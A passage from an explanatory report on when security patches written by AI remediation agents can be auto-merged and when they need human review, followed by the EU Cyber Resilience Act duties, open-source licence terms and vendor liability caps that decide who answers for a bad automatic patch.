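| Update to a newer version of a component | Often a failed build or test, or trouble reported by earlier users | Auto-merge after tests, a replay of the attack and a few days' wait | Auto-merge without the wait |
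| Local code edit | Sometimes a crash or a complaint, sometimes nothing | Pull request with human review | Merge at once only if no reviewer is available within a day, then review |
| Change to authentication or cryptography | Often only when someone exploits it | Approval by a person who knows the area | Block the attack another way and get the same approval |

#### Version updates

An agent updates a component by changing a version number and perhaps a few calls to the component. The component's maintainers have already released the fix, and other users may have tried it. If the update breaks the program, the team can go back to the old version.

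The table still requires replaying the attack because Afonso and colleagues found that some versions listed as patched remain vulnerable. If the advisory has no working attack, a person should at least confirm that the new version contains a fix. Waiting a few days protects against a malicious release such as Cline 2.3.0.

#### Local edits

Czarniak distinguishes flaws with a clear automatic test from flaws that depend on what the company intended. An agent can test for a memory error by checking whether the program crashes. But if an attempt to get around an access rule fails, the agent can't easily tell whether the rule is sound or the attempt was badly made.

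Local fixes for the first sort of flaw are the most promising code edits to automate. In Czarniak's example, a developer accepts a small change to how a program builds its database queries, made and checked in the editor. But a crash test is better evidence that a flaw exists than that a patch is right, as the patches for the strips showed. Agents still write too many wrong patches to justify merging these edits automatically, except perhaps in an internal tool with few users, no sensitive data and quick rollback.

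#### Authentication and cryptography

Ordinary tests tend to pass even when a login check is faulty or encryption reuses a number it should use only once. The faulty check still lets legitimate users in, though it may let other people in too, and the encryption still encrypts and decrypts correctly.

Czarniak warns against letting an agent fix a complex authorisation flaw directly in the main branch. The invented figures support this warning even during an attack, if a bad patch to the server's login code would do as much damage as the original flaw. *H* would then be $2 million, and review would prevent $300,000 of expected harm, more than the $210,000 lost by waiting.

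The size of a patch is a poor guide to whether it should wait for review. The correct fix for the Auth0 login component was two lines long, but a wrong fix of the same length could have left accounts exposed. It is better to list the files that handle logins, permissions, keys and payments, and to block any agent's change to them until a named person approves it. An ordinary program can enforce this rule regardless of the agent's assessment of the patch.

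#### Urgency scores

Many companies already rank flaws with a risk score. They should use the score to decide which patches people read first, not to auto-merge patches for the highest-scoring flaws. Czarniak gives a sample formula that adds 20% of a severity score, 40% of a score for the exposed system and 40% of a score for the threat, each out of 100. With a severity of 90 and the maximum for the other two, the flaw on the server would score 98. A login flaw under attack could also score 98, and the formula has no term for the chance that a patch is bad or the harm it could do.

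Whatever rule a project adopts, *w* applies only to the model version the project tested. Czarniak recommends pinning that version so that a vendor can't change the model unnoticed. When the vendor retires that version, the project should check the new model's patches by hand for a while before restoring auto-merge, even if the new model is generally better.

### Who answers for a bad automatic patch

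The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software. Most of the duties will fall on manufacturers, including companies that sell software, whether a person or an agent wrote the patch.

The Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay", in proportion to the risk, and to carry out effective and regular security tests and reviews. It doesn't require a person to approve each patch. A company would have to show that its tests were adequate if it auto-merged a bad patch, and to justify the delay if it left a serious flaw open for weeks.

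Where applicable, products must install security updates automatically by default, though users can opt out or postpone them. This speeds up the rollout of both good and bad patches. If a manufacturer has reason to believe that its product no longer meets the requirements, for example because a patch introduced a new vulnerability, it must correct the problem immediately, or withdraw or recall the product where appropriate.

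A manufacturer must also report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of learning of it, give more detail within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. These deadlines should also apply when an agent's patch was meant to fix such a vulnerability but failed.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, and most of its other requirements will apply from December 11, 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirmed both dates in July. Products already on the market by the later date are exempt from the main requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, but the reporting duties still cover them. According to Star, a technology company, the Commission's non-binding guidance does not generally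 treat security updates as substantial modifications. A company therefore shouldn't need to leave an old product unpatched to avoid the new rules.

#### Open-source projects

The Act's preamble excludes people and companies that contribute code to open-source projects they aren't responsible for. This exclusion would seem to cover a volunteer who contributes code, as well as a company whose agent sends a patch to the image library. A project that nobody monetises also generally falls outside the manufacturer's duties, and the foundations that support such projects have lighter duties and face no fines under the Act.

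A manufacturer that builds the image library into a product must still ensure that the library doesn't compromise the product's security. If it finds a flaw in the library, it must report the flaw to the maintainers and fix it in its own product. If it writes a patch, it must share the code with them. These duties are sensible, but companies that use remediation agents may send maintainers many more patches to review, and the Act doesn't oblige them to pay for the review.

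Open-source licences offer users little help when a patch goes wrong. The widely used MIT licence provides software "as is" and disclaims its authors' liability for damages. The Apache 2.0 licence has similar terms, though it lets a distributor offer its own warranty and states that the law may limit the disclaimer in cases such as gross negligence. The library's disclaimer doesn't release a manufacturer from its duties under the Act.

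#### The agent's vendor

Standard contracts make it difficult for a manufacturer to recover its losses from the company that supplied the agent. The 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic left customers responsible for checking the models' output and generally capped each company's liability at the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. The companies promised to cover customers' legal costs mainly for intellectual property claims, not for faulty code. Google requires a developer to approve every CodeMender patch, which similarly leaves the decision with the customer.

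Under a cap like that, a payments company that spent $20,000 on an agent in the past year could recover at most $20,000 of the $600,000 a harmful patch cost it. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap. Otherwise the company should count the full $600,000 loss when deciding whether to wait for a reviewer.
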